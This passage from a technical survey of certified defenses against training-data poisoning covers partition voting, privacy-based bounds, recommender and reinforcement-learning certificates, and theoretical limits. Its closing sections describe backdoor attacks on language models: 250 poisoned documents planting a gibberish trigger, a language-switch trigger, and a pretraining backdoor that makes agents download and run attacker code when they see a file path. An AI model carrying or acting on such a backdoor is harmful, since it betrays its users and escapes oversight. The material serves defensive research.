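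- **Prediction:** One more yes-or-no variable per test input records the class that the final weights give it.

The method approximates nothing between updates, so it is sound and complete if the solver finishes. The interval methods are only sound, so when a proof fails, the cause could be either the data or the bounds.

The number of variables grows quickly. A network with 50 hidden units, trained for 100 updates on batches of 100, needs 500,000 yes-or-no variables for its units alone. The constraints also multiply unknown weights by unknown outputs, which makes the problem even harder. Sosnin and colleagues tested the method only on the linear models described earlier, which have no hidden layers and learned from at most 320 examples.

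On these small datasets, the interval methods certified nothing. The mixed-integer program starts from similar bounds and improves on them, so its result is at least as good as theirs, even when it runs out of time.

### Unmodified training, but only on a small scale

Direct verification lets a defender keep a single model and, in principle, an ordinary training procedure. In the experiments, however, the training procedure had to be adapted to make the proof work. The interval method needs large batches and few updates, as well as clipping if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, and it gives weaker results with more than two classes. Its MNIST certificate covers three updates, while the privacy-based certificates for CIFAR-10 cover 3,125 but require many trained models and hold only with high probability.

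Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their bounds with voting, which could raise the certified radius above half the number of partitions, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed for label flips with infinitely wide networks. This is harder for ordinary networks because partitioning leaves each model with a small dataset, and on small datasets the interval bounds have so far been too wide to certify anything.

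## Do the guarantees extend to reinforcement learning and recommenders?

The certificates so far protect one prediction for one input. A game-playing program instead makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets later, and a recommender returns a list of items. In both cases, the defender has to decide what counts as one poisoned unit and what the guarantee covers. For games, the unit is usually a recording of a whole game, and the guarantee covers either a single action or the total reward. For recommenders, the unit is a fake user, and the guarantee covers part of the list.

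### Voting on actions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn as much reward as possible. Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded experience, which may come from strangers. Each recording, called a trajectory, lists the situations, actions and rewards of one game. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies partition voting to trajectories. The defender trains one policy per partition, the policies vote on every action, and DPA's formula gives each action's certified radius, measured in trajectories. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, no matter how many of its steps differ.

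Votes can be close at a difficult step even if the policies agreed just before it, so Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes from recent steps. In their example, six policies choose between two actions. At the current step they split 3 to 3, the tie goes to the first action, and one poisoned policy can change the result. Over the last seven steps, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6. Each poisoned policy can cut this lead by at most 14, so two cannot change the result. A third scheme picks the window with the largest average margin. Here it tolerates only one poisoned policy, because an attacker who controls two can make the defense switch to a shorter window.

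Votes from earlier steps help only if the right action rarely changes between steps. The table shows the average reward without poisoning for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard learning algorithm. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, in Breakout a paddle keeps a ball in play, and Highway is a driving simulator.

| Environment | Current step only | Last 2 steps | Last 4 steps | Flexible, up to 5 steps |
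|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 11.0 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Breakout | 60.3 | 37.9 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Highway | 29.1 | 16.6 | 13.4 | 22.5 |

Counting old votes also improved the certificates on Freeway, but the simple vote was often better on Highway and Breakout. Freeway had the most stable actions, followed by Highway and then Breakout.

### From one action to the total reward

Certifying every action in a recorded game doesn't certify the whole game. If an attack changes the tenth action, the game moves into new situations for which nobody has calculated a radius. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* describes the same problem in text, where changing one word affects all later ones. If the environment involves no chance, an attack smaller than the smallest radius of any action in the game leaves the game unchanged, but that radius can be zero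 if the vote on even one action is close.

For larger attacks, Wu and colleagues calculate how low the total reward could fall. At each step, they first list every action that an attacker with budget K could bring about. Let n_a be the number of votes for action a. The attacker can make a win only if

Σ max(n_a′ − n_a − K + 1[a′ < a], 0) ≤ K,

where the sum runs over the other actions a′, and 1[a′ < a] handles ties as in DPA's formula. At best, K poisoned policies raise a to n_a + K votes, and the sum counts the votes that they must take from actions still ahead of it.

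Suppose that 20 policies vote for left, 16 for right and 14 for staying put, and that ties go to the action named first. With a budget of two, only left can win. With three, right can also win, and with four, any of the three actions can. The search follows each possible action to the next situation, lists the possible actions there, and continues to the end of the game. The guarantee is the lowest total reward on any branch. This bound may be too pessimistic, because the search lets the attacker control a different set of K policies at every step, while a real attacker has to use the same set throughout.

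The tree can grow exponentially. Three possible actions at each of 30 steps would give about 200 trillion branches. Wu and colleagues therefore searched only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout, but all 30 of Highway. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that these limits mean COPA can certify a total reward of at most 5 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout. In their own tests without poisoning, COPA's policies earned about 16 in Freeway and 326 in Breakout. The search also requires a finite list of actions and an environment without randomness, although Wu and colleagues suggest that sampling could extend it to random environments.

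### Bounding the average reward

Liu and colleagues avoid the tree by training 50 policies with differential privacy and bounding the expected reward directly. Let J be the expected reward without poisoning, b the largest possible reward, and ε and δ the privacy parameters for an attack of a given size. If rewards cannot be negative, the expected reward after the attack is at least

e^(−ε)(J − bδ).

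With J = 20, b = 30, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the guarantee is 12.1. Like Ma and colleagues' bound, it covers only average performance. It also works when actions are continuous, as in Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, where the strongest noise lowered the average reward from 96.5 to 83.4.

The method covers attackers who interfere while the data is being recorded and attackers who alter individual steps afterwards. In the first case, a single change can affect the rest of a trajectory, so the budget is measured in whole trajectories. In the second, it is measured in steps. The table gives the average radius for a single action, again with DQN.

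| Game | Defense | Average reward | Radius in trajectories | Radius in single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | COPA, 50 partitions | 16.4 | 10.1 | – |
| Freeway | Private training, σ = 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 145.5 |
| Freeway | Private training, σ = 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 160.0 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | COPA, 50 partitions | 325.7 | 6.6 | – |
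| Breakout | Private training, σ = 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Breakout | Private training, σ = 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |

At a similar reward, private training has a much larger radius than COPA on Freeway but only a slightly larger one on Breakout. COPA's radius cannot exceed 25 with 50 partitions. The radii are also in different units, since Liu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as one change and COPA counts it as two.

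Liu and colleagues report that their policies keep at least half of the total reward when 7.17% of the Freeway trajectories are poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. On Breakout the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. Liu and colleagues' percentages correspond to 70 of 976 trajectories on Freeway and about 75 of 3,648 on Breakout. The percentages exaggerate the difference between the methods, because COPA's must refer to larger datasets (0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of a trajectory) and its guarantee is of a different kind, covering one short game from a fixed start.

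There are two reasons to treat the new figures with caution. Liu and colleagues estimate J from ten games with each of the 50 policies and treat the 500 results as independent, which gives a margin of error of about 9% of the largest possible reward. But ten games with the same policy depend on the same training run, and with only 50 independent results the margin would be about 28%. Their privacy analysis also takes its central definition from *Enhancing the Antidote*, in which Saxena and colleagues found an error concerning attacks on several examples. If the new calculation repeats that error, its radii need the same correction.

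### Fake users in a recommender

A recommender learns from a table of ratings with one row per user. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defends against an attacker who adds up to e fake users, each of whom may rate any number of items in any way. The defender draws many random samples of users, trains a recommender on each, and recommends the N items that come up most often. The certificate guarantees that at least r items from a chosen set stay among the N under any such attack. The set can be the original recommendations or the items the user is known to like.

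This is bagging with users in place of training examples. Separate partitions would work poorly because many recommenders make suggestions only for users in their training data, so each user would receive just one vote. If each sample contains 200 of 943 users, every user appears in about 21% of the samples.

Suppose a film service recommends three films and each base recommender suggests one. Among the samples that include a particular user, the base recommenders suggest film A in 40%, B in 25%, C in 15%, D in 8%, E in 7% and F in 5%. After the attack, 20% of these samples contain a fake user. The unaffected samples give A 32% of the vote, B 20%, C 12%, D 6.4% and E 5.6%, and the attacker decides how to distribute the other 20%.

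Giving the full 20% to D pushes C off the list. To leave only one of the original three films, the attacker would have to lift two rivals above B. D and E would need at least 40% between them but can reach only 32%, so at least two of the three films stay on the list. The original bagging proof treats each rival separately, as if D and E could both receive the full 20%, so it would guarantee only A.

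Jia and colleagues tested this defense on three MovieLens datasets of film ratings, training 100,000 recommenders for each of the two smaller ones. Without poisoning, the ensembles were about as accurate as single recommenders. With a common method based on similarities between items, 33.3% of an ensemble's ten recommendations on the smallest dataset were among the user's held-out films, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender. On the middle dataset, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. On the largest, with ten million ratings, a single fake user reduced the guarantee from the original bagging proof to zero, while PORE still certified some recommendations.

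The budgets are still small. With 943 users and samples of 200, one fake user appears in about 21% of a genuine user's samples, and at least one of three fake users appears in about half. At these settings, the formula in *PORE* cannot certify a list of ten films against more than ten fake users, even if every sample led to the same favorite film. Limiting how many films each user can rate might help, since one fake user can currently rate all 1,682.

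The guarantee is suited to defending against an attacker who wants to spoil the recommendations in general. A certificate for nine of ten recommended items still leaves one place open, which is all a seller needs to promote one product. Jia and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. Their calculation also requires a clean table of ratings, because the proof covers adding fake users but not removing them.

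### An attacker who watches the model learn

Some models keep learning from user feedback after release, so an attacker can observe each update before choosing the next poisoned example. DPA's certificate holds for every dataset within the radius, so it covers poison chosen adaptively as long as the clean data stays the same. But the radius is fixed, so an attacker who keeps adding poisoned examples will eventually exceed it.

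Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, therefore limit the rate of poisoning instead. Each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability. When it is, the attacker, who knows the model's current parameters θ, chooses the example's value z from an allowed set. Each update depends only on the current parameters and the new example, so choosing inputs to steer the model is a control problem. Bose and colleagues use this formulation, which *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) had used to design attacks, to bound the effect an attacker can have.

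Let ℓ(θ) be the loss that the attacker wants to increase and θ′ the parameters after the next update. For any function λ, the long-run average loss is at most the largest value, over all θ and z, of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ).

To see why, suppose this expression never exceeds B. Adding it up over many updates cancels every λ term except the first and the last, which hardly matter once the total is divided by the number of updates. The average loss therefore cannot exceed B. The defender looks for the λ that gives the smallest B.

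For example, suppose a model estimates the average delivery time of parcels and moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new report. Genuine times have a standard deviation of two days. Five percent of reports are false, by up to ten days from the true average. Let x be the size of the estimate's error, so the loss is x², and choose λ = 7x². If the attacker always pushes the estimate further from the truth, the expression equals

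0.616 + 0.63x − 0.33x²,

which never exceeds 0.92. The average squared error is therefore at most 0.92, however cleverly the attacker reacts. Without an attack it is 0.21. An attacker who simply reports ten days too many every time achieves 0.70, so the true worst case lies between 0.70 and 0.92.

Bose and colleagues derive such bounds for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They use the bounds to choose settings such as the learning rate. Because the clean data isn't known in advance, they tune these settings on similar datasets. To classify handwritten ones and sevens, for example, they tuned on other pairs of digits. They tested poisoning rates of 1% to 5% on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. The loss under three kinds of attack, including label flips and changes guided by the model's gradient, always stayed below the bound.

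They also tested a linear model that predicts how people rate the helpfulness and correctness of a chatbot's answers, a step in tuning language models to human preferences. Badly chosen settings made the model vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and the bound correctly identified those settings as risky.

Bose and colleagues report that adding tuned noise to the updates made estimates of averages much more accurate under attack. This is puzzling because extra noise can only raise the bound in their own formula, and it would increase the error in the parcel example. The method also bounds only an average loss and doesn't certify individual predictions, and they leave deep networks to future work.

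## How much poisoning can any defense tolerate?

A certified radius is a lower bound on what one defense can withstand, so a better defense might prove a larger one. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed an upper limit for every defense. They conjectured that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defense that trains on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. With that much poison, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, so even the best learner can't count on getting n clean ones.

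### The conjecture and its attacker

The formal version concerns a single input x and its most probable label y. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts y with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that for every learner and every training set size N, some attack makes the learner no more likely to predict y than random guessing among the classes. This attack needs, on average, at most a constant multiple of N/n insertions and deletions. Nobody has specified the constant, so the conjecture gives a scaling rule but not a number for any particular dataset.

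The attacker knows the learner and the distribution of the clean data. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set must also swap the learner's predictions. This rules out a learner that always predicts "cat", which no poison can affect.

The amount of poisoning a defense can tolerate differs between inputs. A handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so its classification should tolerate more poison. The limit for each input also assumes that the attacker is targeting only that input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that applying such limits to many inputs at once overestimates the attacker, because a single poisoned training set may not be able to affect all of them.

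### Why the two quantities are linked

Let U and V be two data distributions under which x has different correct labels, and let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The coupling lemma lets us draw examples in pairs, u from U and v from V, so that u and v differ with probability δ.

Among n such pairs, the chance that at least one differs is at most nδ. If none differs, a learner receives the same training set from both distributions and gives the same answer. The probability of any given answer therefore differs between U and V by at most nδ. To be right 90% of the time under both, a learner must give U's label with probability at least 90% under U and at most 10% under V, so nδ must be at least 0.8. If δ is 0.01, the learner needs at least 80 examples.

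Given clean data from U, the attacker can use the same pairing to replace each u with its partner v. This changes δN examples on average, or 500 out of 50,000, and the result has the same distribution as clean data from V. A learner that would have been right about x under V is therefore wrong about x here.

Learning thus takes at least about 1/δ examples, and an attack takes at most about δN replacements. If 1/δ examples are also enough for learning, then n is about 1/δ and the attack needs about N/n replacements, which matches the conjecture.

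### Where the proof works and where it fails

Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the two halves for a task in which the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn which label belongs to each group. With ten groups, 22 random examples include one from the right group 90% of the time, so n is 22. In general, n is about 2.3k. For the attack, there is always at least one wrong label that the learner gives with probability at most 1/k. The attacker swaps that label with the correct one throughout the training set, so the learner now gives the correct label with probability at most 1/k. The swap relabels 2N/k examples, or 10,000 of 50,000 when k is ten. That is about four and a half times N/n, and the ratio is nearly the same for any large k.

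The opposite extreme is a task with m equally common inputs whose labels are unrelated. The learner can only memorize, so it must have seen x itself to label it correctly, and n is proportional to m. The attacker deletes every copy of x, which takes N/m deletions on average.

They also study classes that form round Gaussian clouds, and prove a minimum for n and a matching attack size that suffices. But the conjecture also requires a learner that succeeds with about that minimum number of examples, and telling two overlapping clouds apart can take far more. If their total variation distance is 0.01, 90% reliability takes about 10,000 examples instead of 100. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* lists only the first two tasks as proved.

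The conjecture as stated fails when labels are very noisy. Suppose every training example is the same photograph, which 51% of labelers call a cat and 49% a dog. A majority vote needs about 4,100 labels to be right 90% of the time, so with a million labels N/n is about 240. "Cat" leads by about 20,000 labels, so an attacker has to delete about that many to create a tie. As the split approaches 50–50, the ratio of the deletions needed to N/n grows without limit, so no constant factor can correct the rule. The conjecture should therefore be restricted to tasks where a few clean examples are enough to determine the answer.

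### What this means for partition voting

Suppose the defender divides N examples into N/n partitions of n examples each. If the correct class leads by a share τ of the votes, DPA's certified radius is about τN/(2n). Where the conjecture holds and the base models learn as efficiently as possible, no defense can beat this radius by more than a constant factor. Wang and Feizi's rule also sets the number of partitions to N/n.

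On CIFAR-10, if each base model needs 1,000 images, DPA is limited to 50 partitions and a radius of 25. A better voting rule might raise the radius, but only by a constant factor if the conjecture applies. If each base model needed only 100 images, DPA could use 500 partitions, and the maximum radius would rise to 250.

In the photograph example, partitions of 4,100 labels would be far too large. With one label per partition, each base model is right only 51% of the time, but DPA certifies about 10,000 changes, half the number the attacker needs. Voting can therefore remain close to the best possible defense even where N/n is the wrong limit. For noisy tasks, the best partitions may be too small to give accurate base models.

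### Stronger guarantees from more efficient learners

To test whether better learning strengthens the guarantee, Wang, Levine and Feizi trained DPA's base models with AutoAugment, which alters training images according to rules found by an automated search. The new base models matched the old ones' accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on the German traffic signs. They then increased the number of partitions until base-model accuracy fell back to its old level. At similar certified accuracy, DPA could withstand attacks roughly twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on the traffic signs.

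Besides using augmentation, the new models trained on batches of 16 images instead of 128, with a lower learning rate, for three to five times as many passes over the training data. The experiment therefore shows the value of the whole training recipe, but not how much of the gain came from augmentation.

The source of the rules also matters for the certificate. One set came from a search on CIFAR-10 itself, so an attacker who had poisoned that data might have influenced the rules for every base model. Rules from ImageNet gave a similar improvement on CIFAR-10 and avoid this problem if ImageNet is clean. For the traffic signs, the rules came from photographs of house numbers.

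On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbor defenses of Jia and colleagues tolerate much more poison than DPA if low accuracy is acceptable. This advantage seems to come from their features and not from a better way of combining votes, so it may not count against DPA's near-optimality, as it first appeared to. The nearest-neighbor defenses use fixed edge features, whereas DPA's networks learned from raw pixels. Wang, Levine and Feizi gave DPA the same edge features and used nearest-neighbor base models, each of which cast no vote if none of its training images was close enough to the input. DPA's certified accuracy then came close to that of the nearest-neighbor defenses.

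### What learning theory has proved

Learning theorists usually ask how many inputs an attacker can target successfully, rather than whether an attack succeeds on one fixed input. They consider a class of possible rules, such as all linear classifiers, and often assume that one rule in the class labels everything correctly.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved that if such a class is learnable from clean data, it remains learnable when the number of poisoned examples, b, grows more slowly than the number of training examples, N. Their defense divides the data into about √(bN) parts. With a million examples, 100 of them poisoned, that gives 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the attacker can reach at most 1% of the parts. As N grows, the parts become larger and the attacker can reach a smaller share of them, so the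 error approaches zero and almost every prediction is certified against at least b poisoned examples.

A defender who wants a single model can train it on a random sample of √(N/b) examples, which is again 100. If the attacker can't predict which examples will be drawn, the sample contains poison at most 1% of the time, but this version provides no certificate.

Gao and colleagues also proved a negative result for defenses against attackers who control a fixed share of the data, however small. Their example has two circles of points in three dimensions, one above the other, with a different label on each. For almost any target point, the attacker can flip the labels on a short arc around it and on the arc directly opposite on the other circle. A tilted plane still separates the labels perfectly, because there are no points between the circles to rule it out. Any learner that would learn clean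 data accurately will therefore also learn the false pattern once it has enough examples.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proved that some learner keeps the error below a constant times ηd when the attacker replaces a share η of the data. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that separate points in a plane, d is 3.

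The two results are compatible because this learner makes some errors even when nobody attacks. It splits N examples into about 7ηN parts of 1/(7η) examples each and trains a model on each part. With a million examples and 0.1% poison, it trains 7,000 models on about 143 examples each, and the attacker can affect at most a seventh of the models. With ten times as much data and the same share of poison, it would train more models, but still on only about 143 examples each. Such models are too crude to learn a pattern that covers 0.1% of the data, whether the pattern is planted by the attacker or genuine.

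Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor on every distribution. To see why, suppose that each of d rare inputs makes up a share η of the data and could have either label. An attacker who can replace ηN examples can replace all the examples of any one of these inputs, so all d are vulnerable, and together they make up a share ηd of the data.

This agrees with the lethal dose rule. In the worst case, a class with VC dimension d needs about d/ε clean examples to reach an error of ε. Dividing N by that number gives εN/d, the number of poisoned examples at which the error reaches ε in Hanneke and colleagues' theorem. They in effect proved a version of the rule for average error on yes-or-no tasks without noise.

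With noisy labels, even the best rule in the class has some error. The same kind of vote then has an error of at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a constant times ηd. For any deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which an attacker can force about twice the best rule's error, even as the share of poisoned data approaches zero. Whether a randomized learner could avoid this is an open question.

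Knowing the distribution in advance can help the defender. For linear classifiers trained on N points spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that the number of poisoned points a defense can tolerate is proportional to N/√D. In 10,000 dimensions, their theorem certifies 99% of inputs when about 0.002% of a large enough dataset is poisoned, and their attack defeats 99% of inputs when 20% is poisoned. Both limits are proportional to N/√D, but they differ by a factor of 10,000.

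### Certifying that a prediction is correct

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) certifies that a prediction is correct, not merely unchanged by poisoning, assuming the true rule belongs to a known class.

For example, a defender trains a spam filter on 1,000 e-mails, some of which an attacker may have altered. The best rule that labels a new e-mail spam makes 3 errors on the training data, and the best rule that labels it ordinary makes 41. If the true rule makes no errors on the clean data and the attacker altered at most 40 e-mails, the true rule makes at most 40 errors on the altered data, so it must label the new e-mail spam. The defender can find both error counts by running an ordinary training program twice, adding more than 1,000 copies of the new e-mail labeled spam the first time and ordinary the second.

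No method that guarantees correctness can cover more inputs. Suppose the true rule and a rival rule give different labels to the new e-mail and to 80 training e-mails. An attacker who relabels 40 of those 80 produces a dataset that could have come from either rule with 40 labels changed, so no learner can determine which rule is true.

For linear classifiers on evenly spread data in nine dimensions, Balcan and colleagues calculate that this method can guarantee more than 80% of predictions against 1% poison, given enough data. The method cannot guarantee any predictions for a class of models that can fit any labels, as very large neural networks often can, because both labels for a new input would be compatible with a perfect fit to the training data.

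### Attacks that need about √N changes

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that about √N replacements can be enough if the attacker's goal has a non-negligible chance of happening without an attack. For large N, √N is far less than N/n and grows more slowly than N, so the result seems to conflict with both the conjecture and Gao and colleagues' positive result.

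The proof uses concentration of measure. Suppose 1% of clean training sets would lead a learner to misclassify a particular photograph. When the examples are independent, almost every other training set differs from one of these in only a small number of examples. For 50,000 examples, by a standard inequality, 679 replacements are enough to raise the failure rate from 1% to 99%. If the original rate were one in a million, 927 would be enough. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows how to find such changes in polynomial time instead of only proving that they exist.

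Voting avoids this attack by making failure on clean data extremely rare. In the example with a million cat and dog labels, the chance that "dog" wins without an attack is about 10^−89. The same inequality then allows for more than 10,000 replacements, and creating a tie does take 10,000 flipped labels. In Gao and colleagues' setting, some inputs may keep a substantial chance of failure, but their share of all inputs shrinks as the dataset grows. Hanneke and colleagues likewise note that the √N attacks raise the error on particular inputs, and that the theorems do not determine how many inputs are vulnerable.

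### Rare facts and rare inputs

The memorization task implies that defenses can tolerate little poisoning when information appears in only a few training examples. If c of N examples contain a fact and nothing else implies it, a learner has to draw about N/c examples to see it once. Dividing N by that number gives a tolerance of about c poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset.

Suppose six documents in a collection of a million give the year a village was founded. An attacker who can delete documents can remove this information by deleting all six, while one who can only add documents can insert six that give a different year. The resulting collection would be the same if the new year were correct and the attacker had inserted the original six, so no defense that relies on the documents alone can determine which year is correct. Adding a billion documents about other subjects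 would not help. The defender needs more independent sources on the village or outside evidence about which sources to trust.

DPA may protect such a fact even less. Six documents reach at most six of 50 partitions, and the other 44 base models guess. If their guesses are scattered enough that no wrong year gets more than two votes, the true year wins 6 to 2 and the radius is at most 2. If several of them make the same wrong guess, the true year can lose without any attack. If base models trained without any of the six documents could abstain, as in the nearest-neighbor version of DPA, the vote would be 6 to 0 and the radius at most 3.

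Identical copies create another problem, because a hash that depends only on content sends them all to the same partition, where they produce a single vote. Gao and colleagues avoid this by also hashing each copy's number (first, second, third and so on). Inserting or deleting a copy still affects only one partition.

Some rare inputs are less fragile because a learner may be able to work out the correct outputs for them from common inputs. For example, evening out the brightness of traffic-sign photographs reduces n for a sign photographed at night, which increases how much poison a defense could tolerate. No such adjustment can recover a village's founding year from documents about other villages.

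## How do certified budgets compare with what attacks need?

The N/n rule describes how the best possible defense scales, but it gives no number for a particular dataset. Those numbers come from experiments that certify defenses and experiments that poison models. The table puts DPA's certified budgets on one scale. The first three rows use results from Levine and Feizi, and the last uses results from Wang and Feizi.

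| Dataset | Partitions | Median radius | Share of the training set | Share of an average class | Accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 0.85% | 8.5% | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 0.05% | 2.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | 16 | at most 8 | 0.0006% | at most 0.6% | 18.3% |

The ImageNet entry is the ceiling of k/2. No median exists there, because fewer than half of the predictions are correct.

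The loss in accuracy is larger for datasets lower in the table. Levine and Feizi report no accuracy for a single model trained on all the data, but ordinary networks commonly reach about 99% on MNIST and the traffic signs and well over 90% on CIFAR-10. Compared with those figures, DPA loses about 6 points on MNIST, 10 on the traffic signs and more than 20 on CIFAR-10. Wang and Feizi directly measured a loss of 34 points on ImageNet.

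### What sixteen partitions cost on ImageNet

Of these studies, only Wang and Feizi's used more than a million images. They made the base models narrower to limit computation. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the layer's width, so k models whose layers are narrower by a factor of √k should together need about as much computation as one full-sized model. This estimate held for training but not for classification, partly because computation in the final layer, which has 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width.

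| Partitions | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 photographs | Accuracy of a base model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds | – | 52.5% |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 30 seconds | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 56 seconds | 15.4% | 23.6% |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds | 10.9% | 18.3% |

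Voting adds only three to eight percentage points to a base model's accuracy, so ensembles of inaccurate base models were still inaccurate. Wang and Feizi base their rule of thumb for the number of partitions, the data-to-complexity ratio, on this evidence. A model trained on a third of ImageNet is right 33% of the time, so by this rule the dataset is too small to split into even three partitions without losing accuracy, and three partitions could certify only one insertion or deletion.

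### What attackers use against undefended models

The number of poisoned photographs a backdoor attack needs depends heavily on how easy the trigger is to learn. When Wang and Feizi used a black square of 16 by 16 pixels as the trigger against a single model, 64 poisoned photographs were enough to send 85% of the patched test photographs to the target class, and 128 were enough for 95%. When the trigger was a single black pixel, 384 poisoned photographs had almost no effect, and 1,281 sent 67% to the target class.

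Because these attacks modify existing photographs, the ceiling of eight changes for DPA with 16 partitions covers only four of them.

Attacks that change the pixels only slightly usually involve more images. The tests in *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for finding poisoned examples, use 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 250 on Tiny ImageNet. The 500 images are 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and over a hundred times the maximum number of modifications that DPA's median radius of 9 can cover. However, researchers chose these sizes for a benchmark, and smaller attacks might also work.

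An attacker who can put content on the web can far exceed these numbers. According to a survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The attack works because the content at a web address can change after a dataset's curators see it and before later users download it.

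### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Earlier experiments on language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share matters.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They used three random seeds for every combination,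 for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

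The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

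In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of these into one batch made the attack less efficient. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

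In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples needed depended little on dataset size. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples pushed the success of the German backdoor above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number required by only about a sixth, though they warn that other formulas would fit about as well. Changing the learning rate had a larger effect, moving the number required from 20 to 90.

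Percentages are a poor way to compare a certificate with a backdoor attack. DPA's median certified radius on CIFAR-10 is nine training examples, or 0.018% of the data. That percentage is over a hundred times the share that was enough to poison the largest language model tested, even though that attack used 250 examples.

These results have limits. The backdoors were crude, and further training weakened them. When Souly and colleagues continued to fine-tune a poisoned model on 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. They also imitated safety training by teaching models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's effect. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full process that turns a raw model into a product.

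### Results from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agents download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

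One trigger was a file path containing the name of an AI company, which could occur on that company's computers without any action by the attacker. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate had been 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, so the later stages did not reduce it. With a trigger made of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, the rate was only 10.5%.

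The outcomes may differ because Hu and colleagues' clean training contained nothing that contradicted the backdoor, whereas Souly and colleagues' simulated safety training dealt directly with the unwanted behavior. Hu and colleagues' attack was also much larger: 0.1% of the corpus is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the text in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. But at the lowest rate, 0.0005%, the poison was 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in those documents, and the largest model still issued the command some of the time.

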